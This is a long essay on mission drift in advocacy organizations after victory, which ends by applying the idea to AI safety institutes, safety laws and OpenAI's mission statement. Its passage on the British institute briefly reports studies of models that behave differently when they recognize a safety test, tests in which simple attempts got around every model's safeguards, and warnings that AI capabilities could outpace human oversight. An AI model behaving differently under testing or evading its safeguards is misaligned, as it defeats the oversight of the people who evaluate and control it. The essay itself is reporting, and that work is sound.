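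For these groups the ruling was a partial victory, and they worried about its effect on their donors. Kevin Jennings of the Arcus Foundation told the Chronicle that the ruling might create "a false impression that this problem is solved." Mara Keisling, who ran the National Center for Transgender Equality, said that greater public awareness of transgender people had not brought more money to the organizations that support them. Nonprofit Quarterly reported the next year that several foundations and donors had reduced their support for gay and transgender rights, citing the marriage ruling.

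Freedom to Marry's farewell party may have strengthened that impression, although Wolfson told the guests the movement's work was far from done. But the ruling was front-page news, so some donors would surely have left anyway. By closing, the campaign at least stopped competing for the remaining money.

Some observers thought Freedom to Marry was closing too soon. Reason described a sociologist's comparison with school desegregation, which resistant Southern states put off for years after the Supreme Court ordered it. But same-sex marriage was easier to put into practice. A school district had to reassign thousands of children, while a county clerk can issue a marriage license the same day, and a clerk who refuses is easy to identify and sue.

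### The marriage ruling in 2026

Same-sex marriage is still legal throughout the United States. The Human Rights Campaign's *Months After SCOTUS Refuses to Revisit Marriage Equality* (2026) reports 823,000 married same-sex couples, more than twice the number in 2015.

The Court looked less committed to *Obergefell* in 2022, when it overturned the constitutional right to abortion and Justice Clarence Thomas called for it to reconsider the marriage ruling too. Congress responded that year with the Respect for Marriage Act, which requires the federal government and every state to recognize same-sex marriages that were valid where the couple married. The act does not require states to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples, so it would only partly replace *Obergefell* if the Court overturned it.

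The most direct challenge came from Kim Davis, who asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Obergefell*. Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk, owed $100,000 in damages after refusing to give a same-sex couple a marriage license. The justices declined to hear her case on November 10, 2025, without giving a reason, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court declines to hear case on constitutionality of same-sex marriage*. Declining a case does not set a precedent, and the Court can still hear another challenge.

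Opponents have kept looking for that case. Legislators in several states have proposed resolutions urging the Court to revisit the ruling. Talking Points Memo's *In SCOTUS Anti-Trans Decision, Christian Right Sees Path to Ending Obergefell* describes how two decisions against transgender athletes in mid-2026 encouraged religious conservatives. In October Justice Samuel Alito published a book criticizing the marriage ruling as a threat to religious believers, according to The Advocate's *Samuel Alito blames marriage equality for America's 'decisive' turn 'against religious liberty'* (2026). Republican support for same-sex marriage has fallen from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent, according to Gallup figures cited by the Human Rights Campaign.

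The fall in Republican support is the best argument that Freedom to Marry closed too early, because the campaign specialized in persuading people outside its own camp. It had run advertisements with Mormon families and a retired Republican senator. But Republican support was higher in 2022, six years after the campaign closed, than it is now, so the closure did not cause an immediate slide. The later fall came during a wider political fight over transgender rights, and a marriage campaign might have had little effect on it.

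Other people have meanwhile done the work of defending same-sex marriage. Many states still have bans that they could enforce again if the Court reversed itself. WHRO's *Virginia voters sign off on all 3 constitutional amendments* (2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, Virginia's voters approved an amendment replacing the ban in their state constitution with a protection for same-sex marriage. A pastor sued shortly before the vote to stop the measure.

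### What made it possible to close

Zald and Ash expected organizations with specific goals to be more likely to disappear after success, and Freedom to Marry fits that expectation well. Its goal was in its name, and anyone could see when the Court had granted it. The Anti-Slavery Society had a broader aim, so its members could quarrel in 1865 over whether they had achieved it. They could agree in 1870 because by then Phillips's side had concentrated on one demand, the vote, which a constitutional amendment appeared to satisfy.

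That made the end point visible, but it was the wrong one by Phillips's standard. He had wanted to continue until Black liberty was beyond peril, and the amendment was a means to that. When the members treated its ratification as if it completed their work, they mistook a means for the end, as Merton's officials did, and so closed the organization.

The two organizations also left their work to very different successors. Freedom to Marry could hand money and staff to established groups that had lawyers, members and a continuing interest in defending the ruling. In 1870 the abolitionists relied mainly on the Republican Party and the federal government, both of which had other concerns and soon lost interest. Black Southerners went on defending their rights at great risk, but they had few powerful allies. Activists, including one of Garrison's grandsons, did not found the National Association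 for the Advancement of Colored People until 1909. It brought lawsuits and lobbied nationally for the rights the amendments had promised.

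## Whether the pattern holds in comparative studies

The organizations described so far are famous, some of them because of what they did after they won, so they are too few and too selectively chosen to support a general claim about what follows victory. Sociologists have assembled a few larger and less selective sets of cases, though most are still small. Their results support parts of Zald and Ash's theory, but nobody has measured how often organizations drift after a victory.

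### Why famous cases mislead

Organizations that survive are easier to study than those that win a law and disband, because they keep archives and employ people who remember their early years. Suppose a hundred groups each win a law, eighty close within two years, and the other twenty stay open by finding something else to do. A scholar who studies only the twenty will find that every one changed its aims after winning, and may conclude that victory causes drift even though most of the groups closed instead. Sills's comparison of the March of Dimes with four other organizations had this weakness, because all five were large enough and lasted long enough to attract scholars.

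The remedy is to start with a list of groups drawn up before the outcomes were known, and to follow all of them, including those that close. Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo took this kind of approach in a 1995 article on which American peace groups closed as the cold war ended.

Critics have applied the word "displacement" both to an organization that took up a new cause, the March of Dimes, and to one that kept its old cause in name, the Townsend clubs. If both change and persistence count as evidence, no case can count against the theory. Leaders add to the confusion by redescribing what they do. Berlan (2013), in *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word*, quotes the management scholar Mark Moore's observation that leaders can restate a mission more abstractly until it covers an activity they already wanted to start. A fair test would specify beforehand what counts as drift, such as a large fall in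 the share of staff who work on the original problem.

### Gamson's 53 challengers

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) is the best-known attempt to study a representative sample. Gamson randomly sampled groups that had challenged the established order in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and traced the histories of 53. He wanted to test the belief, common among political scientists at the time, that American politics was open to any group that organized.

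Gamson asked two things about each group. Did its opponents come to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for some set of interests? And did the people it spoke for gain new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath? The two answers give four outcomes, with his counts:

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response: 20 | Co-optation: 5 |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption: 6 | Collapse: 22 |

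Only five of the 25 groups that won acceptance gained nothing else, so the recognition without results that many activists fear was fairly uncommon. Gamson calls this outcome co-optation, but the word usually has a broader meaning. A group that asked for ten things, got one and stopped asking for the rest could still count as a full response in his scheme.

Gamson found that the successful groups tended to have a single demand and to offer rewards that only members could receive. They were also more bureaucratic, more centralized and less prone to splits than the others. This complicates Michels's argument, since the features he thought would corrupt a movement's aims were common among the movements that won. It also means that a winner's bureaucracy may predate its success, so it is poor evidence that success changed the group.

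Gamson published his complete data, so other sociologists could check his work. In 1980 Jack Goldstone objected to Gamson's choice of cases and treatment of outcomes, and found that a group's organization and tactics had no effect on whether or when it succeeded. He argued that success depended on whether the whole country was in crisis. Giugni (1994) reports in *The outcomes of social movements* that other critics pointed out that trade unions made up a large share of the sample, and that one group's success could depend on another's.

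Most of the later reanalyses supported Gamson's findings. In 1992 Frey and colleagues analyzed Gamson's original data, a version with Goldstone's corrections and a version with their own corrections. They still found that groups did better if they avoided factional fights and did not try to replace their opponents. But they also thought that a good explanation would have to include outside constraints, so Goldstone's objection can't be dismissed entirely. If he was even partly right, some successful groups will have credited their own methods for a victory that a war or a depression made possible.

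Neither side studied what the winners did next. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward came closer in the 1970s, when they argued that governments make concessions to end disruption and take them back once the protests stop. *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements* (Giugni, 2008) reports that researchers have tested this many times on the relief programs of the 1930s and the urban riots of the 1960s without reaching a clear answer.

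### Tests of what happens inside organizations

Louis Zurcher and Russell Curtis carried out the earliest direct test of Zald and Ash's propositions in 1973, using nine of them to study two local campaigns against pornography. Zald and Ash had worked mainly from studies of established national organizations, and Zurcher and Curtis wanted to know whether the propositions also applied to small, new ones. They observed the two groups, interviewed participants and reconstructed each campaign's history.

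The propositions generally held, and Zurcher and Curtis attributed the exceptions to the leaders' outlook, how specific the goal was, and what members got out of belonging. The result is encouraging but weak, because a test with nine propositions, two cases and three ways to explain exceptions would rule out only a theory that was very wrong.

In a 1988 article, Suzanne Staggenborg studied how paid professionals affected thirteen abortion rights organizations, some national and some in Illinois. The movement had won a large victory in 1973, when the Supreme Court legalized abortion, and then had to defend it. Staggenborg found that professionals rarely started organizations or invented new tactics, which was mostly the work of volunteers and unpaid founders. The professionals wrote procedures, divided up the work and secured regular income, and the organizations they ran were more likely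 to survive when public interest fell. These organizations also found it easier to join coalitions, since they could pay someone to attend meetings, but they preferred lobbying and other conventional methods to disruptive protest.

These organizations drifted in their tactics but perhaps not in their aims, since they went on defending legal abortion. Staggenborg's evidence suggests that hiring professionals makes a movement somewhat less inventive but more durable, and durability matters a good deal if opponents are still trying to reverse the victory.

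Debra Minkoff studied a much larger set of organizations in "Bending with the Wind" (1999). She tracked which national women's and racial minority organizations changed their main strategy between 1955 and 1985, for example from providing services to political advocacy. Her records included organizations that later disappeared, so she could also test whether changing helped them survive. She found that change depended on both an organization's structure and the political and financial conditions around it, and that changing strategy did not generally protect an organization from closing. The success of the March of Dimes can make a new mission look like a more reliable way to survive than it is.

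The clearest evidence against an iron law comes from American trade unions, which sociologists had long treated as the standard example of organizations that grow cautious with age. In *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, Voss and Sherman (2000) studied fourteen local unions in northern California and interviewed 29 organizers and officials. They compared locals that had substantially changed their goals and tactics with locals that had changed little. The locals belonged to three national unions, which represented service, hotel and food workers and were all urging their locals to recruit more aggressively.

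Most locals spent their time negotiating contracts and handling members' complaints. Voss and Sherman measured a move away from this work by comparing the number of staff who recruited new members with the number who serviced existing contracts. They also looked at training programs and unconventional tactics, such as public campaigns against a company or alliances with community groups.

A third of the locals changed fully. Voss (2013), in *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*, describes three conditions these locals shared. A political crisis had brought in new leaders. Many of the staff had experience in other social movements, and at least half had come from outside the local's own membership. The national union supplied money and trained organizers, and sometimes removed the old leaders. In the other locals, members wanted to keep the services they were used to, and staff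 feared losing their power or their jobs, much as Michels would have expected.

A third of the fourteen locals is only about five, too few to show that all three conditions are necessary. The proportion is also probably higher than in unions generally, because these locals had national leaders who wanted them to change. The study does show that conservatism can be reversed. *Accidental Revitalization and the Role of Leadership*, a chapter on union renewal, quotes Voss's later judgment that paid staff and central coordination have contributed more consistently to renewal than ordinary members have. Michels thought that concentrated power made organizations timid, but here national officials used it to make locals bolder.

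### Measuring mission drift

Voss and Sherman could count how staff spent their time because they studied only fourteen organizations. Researchers who study thousands usually use tax records. American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, that states their mission and describes their programs. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) looked for changes in the services and clients that nonprofits named in their mission statements, and related them to the organizations' funding and connections. Other researchers have used software to score how closely a mission statement's wording matches the program descriptions, since a low score may indicate drift.

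Work from 2025 and 2026 continues in this direction. One project used a language model to sort nearly 50,000 American mission statements by the United Nations development goals they touched on, and found an average of about two goals each. That measures how broad missions are at one time, and measuring drift would require repeating the exercise over many years. *Nonprofit board characteristics and the likelihood of reported programmatic change* (2026), a doctoral dissertation on small and medium-sized nonprofits around San Antonio, uses the part of the form where charities report on their programs. These reports are closer to what charities do, but they are still the charities' own accounts, and a new program may serve the old mission.

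Recent American politics has shown that the wording of a mission statement can be an unreliable guide to an organization's work. More than 1,000 nonprofits removed or toned down language about race and inequity in the mission statements they filed in 2025, according to a ProPublica analysis reported in Talking Points Memo's *Under Trump, More Than 1,000 Nonprofits Strip DEI Language From Tax Forms*. Seattle Children's Hospital was one of them. The Financial Alliance for Racial Equity renamed itself the Financial Alliance for Representation and Empowerment. The analysis also found that such language had increased after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. A program that compares texts would record a change of mission both times, whether or not the nonprofits' work had changed.

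Researchers can just as easily miss a real change because the mission statement stayed the same. Berlan describes a nonprofit that created a new post to run its programs and within a year moved from scattered one-time projects to a long-term presence in particular communities, all under the same mission statement. Berman (2025), in *The Nonprofit Crisis*, recalls that the large criminal justice organization he led had no mission statement for years, and that he thought printed ones were mostly useless. Data on budgets and staff time are harder to obtain than mission statements, but they are better evidence of whether an organization's work has changed.

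Researchers have also disagreed about the cause of drift. They usually suspect funders. Tremblay Boire (2014) notes that staff, volunteers and new government policies can also trigger it, but focuses on institutional funders, on the theory that organizations adapt to whoever controls the resources they need. Berlan used 14 years of data on 152 nonprofits that worked internationally to test the broader idea that outside pressure drives change, and found little support for it. His four detailed case studies suggested another process, in which groups inside an organization interpret its mission differently and compete to have their interpretations adopted.

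Berlan's result does not rule out influence from funders. A foundation's preferences may affect whom an organization hires, and those people may later win the internal argument. That influence would look like internal politics in a case study and might not appear in a regression. He also chose established organizations, so his sample provides little evidence about nonprofits that refused a funder's terms and closed. Still, anyone who blames a change on money should check whether a faction of the staff had wanted it for years.

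### When a victory provokes its own reversal

An organization can keep its aim and still lose what it won. Four decades after Goldstone's dispute with Gamson, he and the sociologist Bert Useem distinguished victory from success. A movement wins a victory when its target gives in, for example by changing a policy or dismissing an official. It has lasting success only if others with a stake in the matter, such as allies, opponents, officials and the wider public, settle into a new arrangement that supports the change.

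One study compared two student protests against racism that began in 2014 and 2015. At Yale, students demanded a new name for Calhoun College, which honored a leading defender of slavery. Some alumni were attached to the old name, and there was concern that a change would put off donors. The university's president refused in April 2016 for a different reason, arguing that a new name would conceal the harms of slavery. As the protests continued, he appointed a committee to write rules for renaming any building. A second committee applied the rules to Calhoun and unanimously recommended a change. Yale renamed the college in February 2017. The number of Black students in Yale's entering class rose by 27 percent in the two years after the protests.

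At the University of Missouri, students had complained for weeks about racial slurs on campus. When protesters blocked the university president's car at a parade, he waited inside for the police to clear them. A graduate student went on hunger strike, and the football team refused to play until the president left. Missing a single game could have cost the university $1 million. The president and the campus chancellor resigned in November 2015, and the governing board promised new money and training.

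The students had won most of what they asked for. But state legislators saw the resignations as a surrender, and prospective students saw a campus in turmoil. State funding, which had grown 11 percent from 2012 to 2016, fell almost 20 percent by 2018. First-time enrollment dropped by a third in two years, and by 41 percent among Black students.

Useem and Goldstone argue that the target of a protest may concede just to end the pressure, while people outside the dispute react to how the protesters won. At Missouri, those people controlled the budget and the applications, so they could undo more than the university had granted. The concession also weakened the institution that had to carry out the reforms.

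The two universities differ in too many ways for this to be a strong test. Yale is private and very rich, while Missouri depends on tuition and on a legislature that already disliked it. Yale's students were confrontational too, and Missouri's administrators made things worse by ignoring complaints and feuding with each other. Useem and Goldstone reply that a movement should consider such facts when choosing its tactics. That is sensible advice, but it does not show that gentler tactics would have changed the result at Missouri.

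Other evidence makes the general idea more plausible. In 2017, Nicholas Pedriana and Robin Stryker compared three American civil rights laws of the 1960s. Black voting had expanded greatly, but pay and employment still lagged, and many cities remained severely segregated. Useem and Goldstone note that the public had accepted equal voting rights much more widely than integrated neighborhoods. They also expected the right to same-sex marriage to last because public opinion had shifted before the courts acted, and so far the right has lasted.

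### Which claims hold up

In these comparisons, organizations with paid staff and a secure position tend to favor conventional methods, and usually need new people or outside pressure to change course. Staggenborg's organizations and most of the union locals fit this pattern. But success does not inevitably make organizations conservative. Voss and Sherman found locals that became more radical after decades of caution, and SANE had moved in the same direction after 1963.

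The evidence that supporters leave after a visible victory comes mainly from case histories. Supporters left after the polio vaccine and the test ban, and some donors to gay rights groups left after the marriage ruling, so the record is fairly consistent across different causes. But historians may have chosen those cases because the decline was dramatic, and SANE's membership reportedly grew after the freeze campaign had peaked. Supporters seem most likely to leave when the public believes the danger has passed, whether or not it has.

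The available numbers don't measure how often organizations drift. Gamson counted who won, and the one-third figure from Voss and Sherman is the share of locals that reversed an old drift under unusually favorable conditions. Estimating how often drift occurs would require a list of organizations that won something in a given period, their budgets and staffing for perhaps twenty years afterwards, and a record of which ones closed. No one has used data of that kind to test Zald and Ash's prediction that becalmed organizations are the most likely to develop as Michels described.

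## What AI safety has won from governments, and how the new institutes changed

The AI safety field is too young to have twenty years of budgets and staff lists to examine, but it has won enough since 2023 that we can ask how much of its aim it has achieved. Governments have recognized the danger, set up bodies to test AI models and passed some laws. In the United States and Europe, however, a company can still release a frontier model without first proving that it is safe.

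### What the field asked for

The field has no charter, so two public statements from 2023 are the closest thing it has to founding documents. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

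Governments first recognized the risk in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Britain and the United States announced testing institutes at about the same time. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar ones, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

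Laws took longer. Three of them apply directly to frontier labs:

| Law | What it requires of frontier labs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
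| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce their large-scale risks, secure them, and report serious incidents | These duties began in August 2025; the European Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since August 2026 |

The two state laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing, and both are weaker than earlier versions. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required labs to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue over serious harm. The New York legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal. The European law is stronger because it lets the Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

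### What it has not won

The labs never paused, and Congress has not passed binding safety rules for frontier models. President Biden did order companies in October 2023 to report the results of safety tests on their largest models to the government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The American arrangements of 2026 are voluntary. In August the White House finalized a plan under which companies can submit frontier models for testing, but it has not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot tell what the companies agreed to or whether they are doing it. In September Trump brought technology executives together to sign a separate framework for regulating themselves (Leong 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*).

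Britain has not passed binding rules either. In a statement on the UK Parliament website after the 2024 election, its Labour government promised to place "binding requirements on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful systems. In a later letter, UK Parliament was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were enough. There is also no treaty, although Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for one in September 2026, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

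The largest gap is technical. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's institute wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The field has therefore won a partial victory, and a rather small one by the standard of the March 2023 letter. Officials accept that the problem exists and pay people to study it, but they have left most decisions about how to build and release models to the companies.

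### The summits change their names

The 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park was the AI Safety Summit. The hosts of the next one called it the AI Seoul Summit and gave innovation and inclusion as much prominence as safety. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

The names followed a real change in the agenda, as governments became more interested in investment and access to the technology. But the summits' declarations are a poor measure of how seriously each government took the danger. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* describes the refusal as part of a controversy over whether Britain was losing interest in safety. The British government said it refused because the declaration did too little about national security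 and gave too little detail about how global governance would work in practice.

Safety has since returned to the diplomatic agenda through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

### How Britain's institute became a security institute

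Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up earlier in 2023 whose partners included specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behavior by models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its task as ensuring that progress in AI did not catch Britain and the world "off guard." The institute would test advanced models, do safety research and share its findings. Its tests were to cover dangerous uses, loss of human control and effects on society, including biased outputs. It was not a regulator and still cannot compel companies to do anything.

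Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and was to work with the defense ministry's science laboratory. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change," and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

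Kyle's claim was not quite accurate, because the institute's founding plan had covered biased outputs. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programs in his department were dealing with bias. He also wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. Danger from the models themselves is the AI safety field's central concern, and Kyle kept it in the institute's remit when he removed "safety" from its name.

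The government had other reasons to want a new name. It had just published a plan to attract AI companies, which it hoped would raise economic growth. On the day of the renaming, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. The word "security" might well have appealed to a minister who wanted to keep testing for catastrophic risks without sounding like a pessimist.

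Critics saw a larger change. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* noted that "safety" also covers misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* took the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to military and security uses of frontier AI. AI Now, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, argued that such uses could themselves endanger national security, because frontier models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

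The institute's funding did not suffer. The government had given the taskforce £100 million in 2023. By May 2026 the institute had £360 million of government backing and roughly 100 employees, according to The Star. The government added £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). These sums cover different periods, so they don't show how fast funding grew each year. Staff numbers are also hard to compare, because the institute's count of a little over 30 in the spring of 2024 covered only technical researchers, while The Star's figure includes all employees.

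The institute also moved closer to the center of government. In July 2026 Burnham's new government abolished the technology department and gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

### What the British institute published before and after

The institute's published work is better evidence of what it does than its name or Kyle's assurances. In May 2024 it reported tests of five unnamed leading models. The tests covered chemistry and biology, hacking, the ability to act independently, and how easily users could get around the models' safeguards. Simple attempts got around the safeguards of every model. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

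Much of this continued under the new name. The Star reported in May 2026 that the AI Security Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It was also studying whether models behave differently when they recognize a test, because a model that does so could pass a safety test and still be dangerous. The institute says it has more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions. It also continued some research on AI's effects on society. It ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which the journal *Science* published, and in June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask.

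The most prominent recent result came on December 1, 2026, from a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building it with strong defenses and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke in on all 12 runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra on all 11 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his team had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer."

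The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get from them. The change is still striking, because no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

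A hacking test is weak evidence that the institute changed direction, though it fits a security institute, because the taskforce had already brought in cybersecurity specialists in 2023. The report is also weak evidence of the institute's independence, because the institute agreed with the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra for cyber capability.

The letter to Burnham, dated two days before the hacking report, is more informative because it suggests that the institute had not narrowed its work to crime and cyberattacks. In it, the institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months." It believed, with great uncertainty, that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

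### The American center

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in the winter of 2023–24 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that sets measurement standards. The institute was to develop tests and guidance for advanced AI and evaluate models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their new models before and after release, though, like its British counterpart, it could not require them to do so. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The next month Wired reported that new instructions for the institute's outside partners had dropped the terms "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias."

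In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

Under its new remit, the center kept its voluntary agreements with companies and continued to test whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also gained three tasks more concerned with competition between countries: comparing American AI with that of foreign rivals, looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems, and resisting foreign regulation of American companies that the department considered needless.

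Its publications changed accordingly. Under the old name, its best-known reports covered Anthropic and OpenAI models, which it tested jointly with Britain in late 2024. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found them weaker than American models and easier to hijack. These findings are useful, and security was part of the original remit. But a center that publishes mainly on the faults of foreign models does little to help Americans judge the more capable ones built at home.

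The center's budget has remained small. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024, and The Star put the center's funding for 2026 at about the same amount.

The center changed its name again after a presidential order in September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Safety researchers had long used the term for a future AI far more capable than people. Some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate for today's systems, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

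More important changes happened inside the center. An Associated Press investigation in November found that its staff were now reporting informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), from the same investigation, adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In October, the AI company Scale released a test of models' risks in chemistry that it developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

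### A narrower aim, or new words for the same work?

Ministers may have narrowed the institutes' aims and chosen new names to match, or officials may have adopted words their governments liked so that they could keep doing the same work.

In Britain the institute's work mostly stayed the same after February 2025. It kept funding research on loss of control, the AI safety field's central worry, and warned the prime minister about the risk, which suggests that ministers were not trying to drop the subject. The main loss was work on bias. Whether that counts as drift depends on whose aims are used to judge it. The two statements of 2023 did not ask for work on bias, so the AI safety field lost little that it had requested, but researchers who care most about discrimination lost part of what the institute had promised them.

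It is harder to show that the new name protected the work. The extra money in October 2026 came after months of alarming results, and ministers might have given as much to an institute with "safety" still in its name. The published record is also incomplete. According to The Star, the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and companies do not tell it how they train their models.

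In the United States the aim did become narrower, as Lutnick announced, and the center gained tasks that served American companies' interests abroad. But it kept the tests for dangerous capabilities, and its more fashionable name may have made it easier to keep under an administration that disliked the word "safety". The center's silence since then is more damaging than either renaming, because the field had originally asked for outside audits, among other things, and the public cannot rely on an auditor that does not publish its findings.

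Neither case looks much like the process Michels described, in which officials protect their own positions. Politicians made the changes. The Star reports that most of the British staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and that many turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Such people have little reason to protect a government job, although those who expect to return to the industry might hesitate to offend companies there.

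Zald and Ash's point about organizations that depend on a parent fits better. Each institute was created by a particular government and had no members or income of its own, so a minister could quickly change its purpose. Britain's has done well because successive prime ministers wanted what it produces. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would put the American center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law would make it harder for one administration to change the center's purpose without asking Congress, though it would not guarantee the center's independence.

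## OpenAI's mission and its safety teams

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Critics often cite it as a case of mission drift, mainly because it removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings and dissolved three teams between May 2024 and February 2026. Two of the teams prepared for more powerful AI, and the third promoted the company's mission. Dissolving the teams is better evidence of drift than changing the filings, because OpenAI had used the new wording in public since 2018.

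### The mission in the tax filings

The mission statement appears in a short field on Form 990, the charities' yearly return, where a charity is supposed to give the mission its governing body has adopted. According to Willison's *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (2026), the Internal Revenue Service can use this statement to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. But a charity's binding legal purposes are in its certificate of incorporation, and new wording on the form does not change them.

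OpenAI used six versions between 2016 and 2024:

| Returns for | Aim | Safety | Money and openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; will share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Promise to share plans removed |
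| 2020 | "as a whole" removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI "that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Unchanged |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI added the word "safely" to its mission statement in its tax return for 2022 and removed it in the return for 2024. Press accounts differ on when the word appeared, and Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every earlier filing had contained it. But it is not in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, or in the 2021 wording on Intellispect, a website about nonprofits' finances. Every version before 2024 did include the word "safe," so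 the 2024 return was the first with no mention of safety in the mission field.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed that return in November 2025, about three weeks after the company restructured. OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in its 2018 charter, a public statement of principles, so the change is less suspicious than its timing makes it look. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces the return for 2018, lists the charter among that year's accomplishments. For years, OpenAI had given the public a short mission and the tax authority a longer one, and the change made them match. Further down the return Altman signed, OpenAI still described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity."

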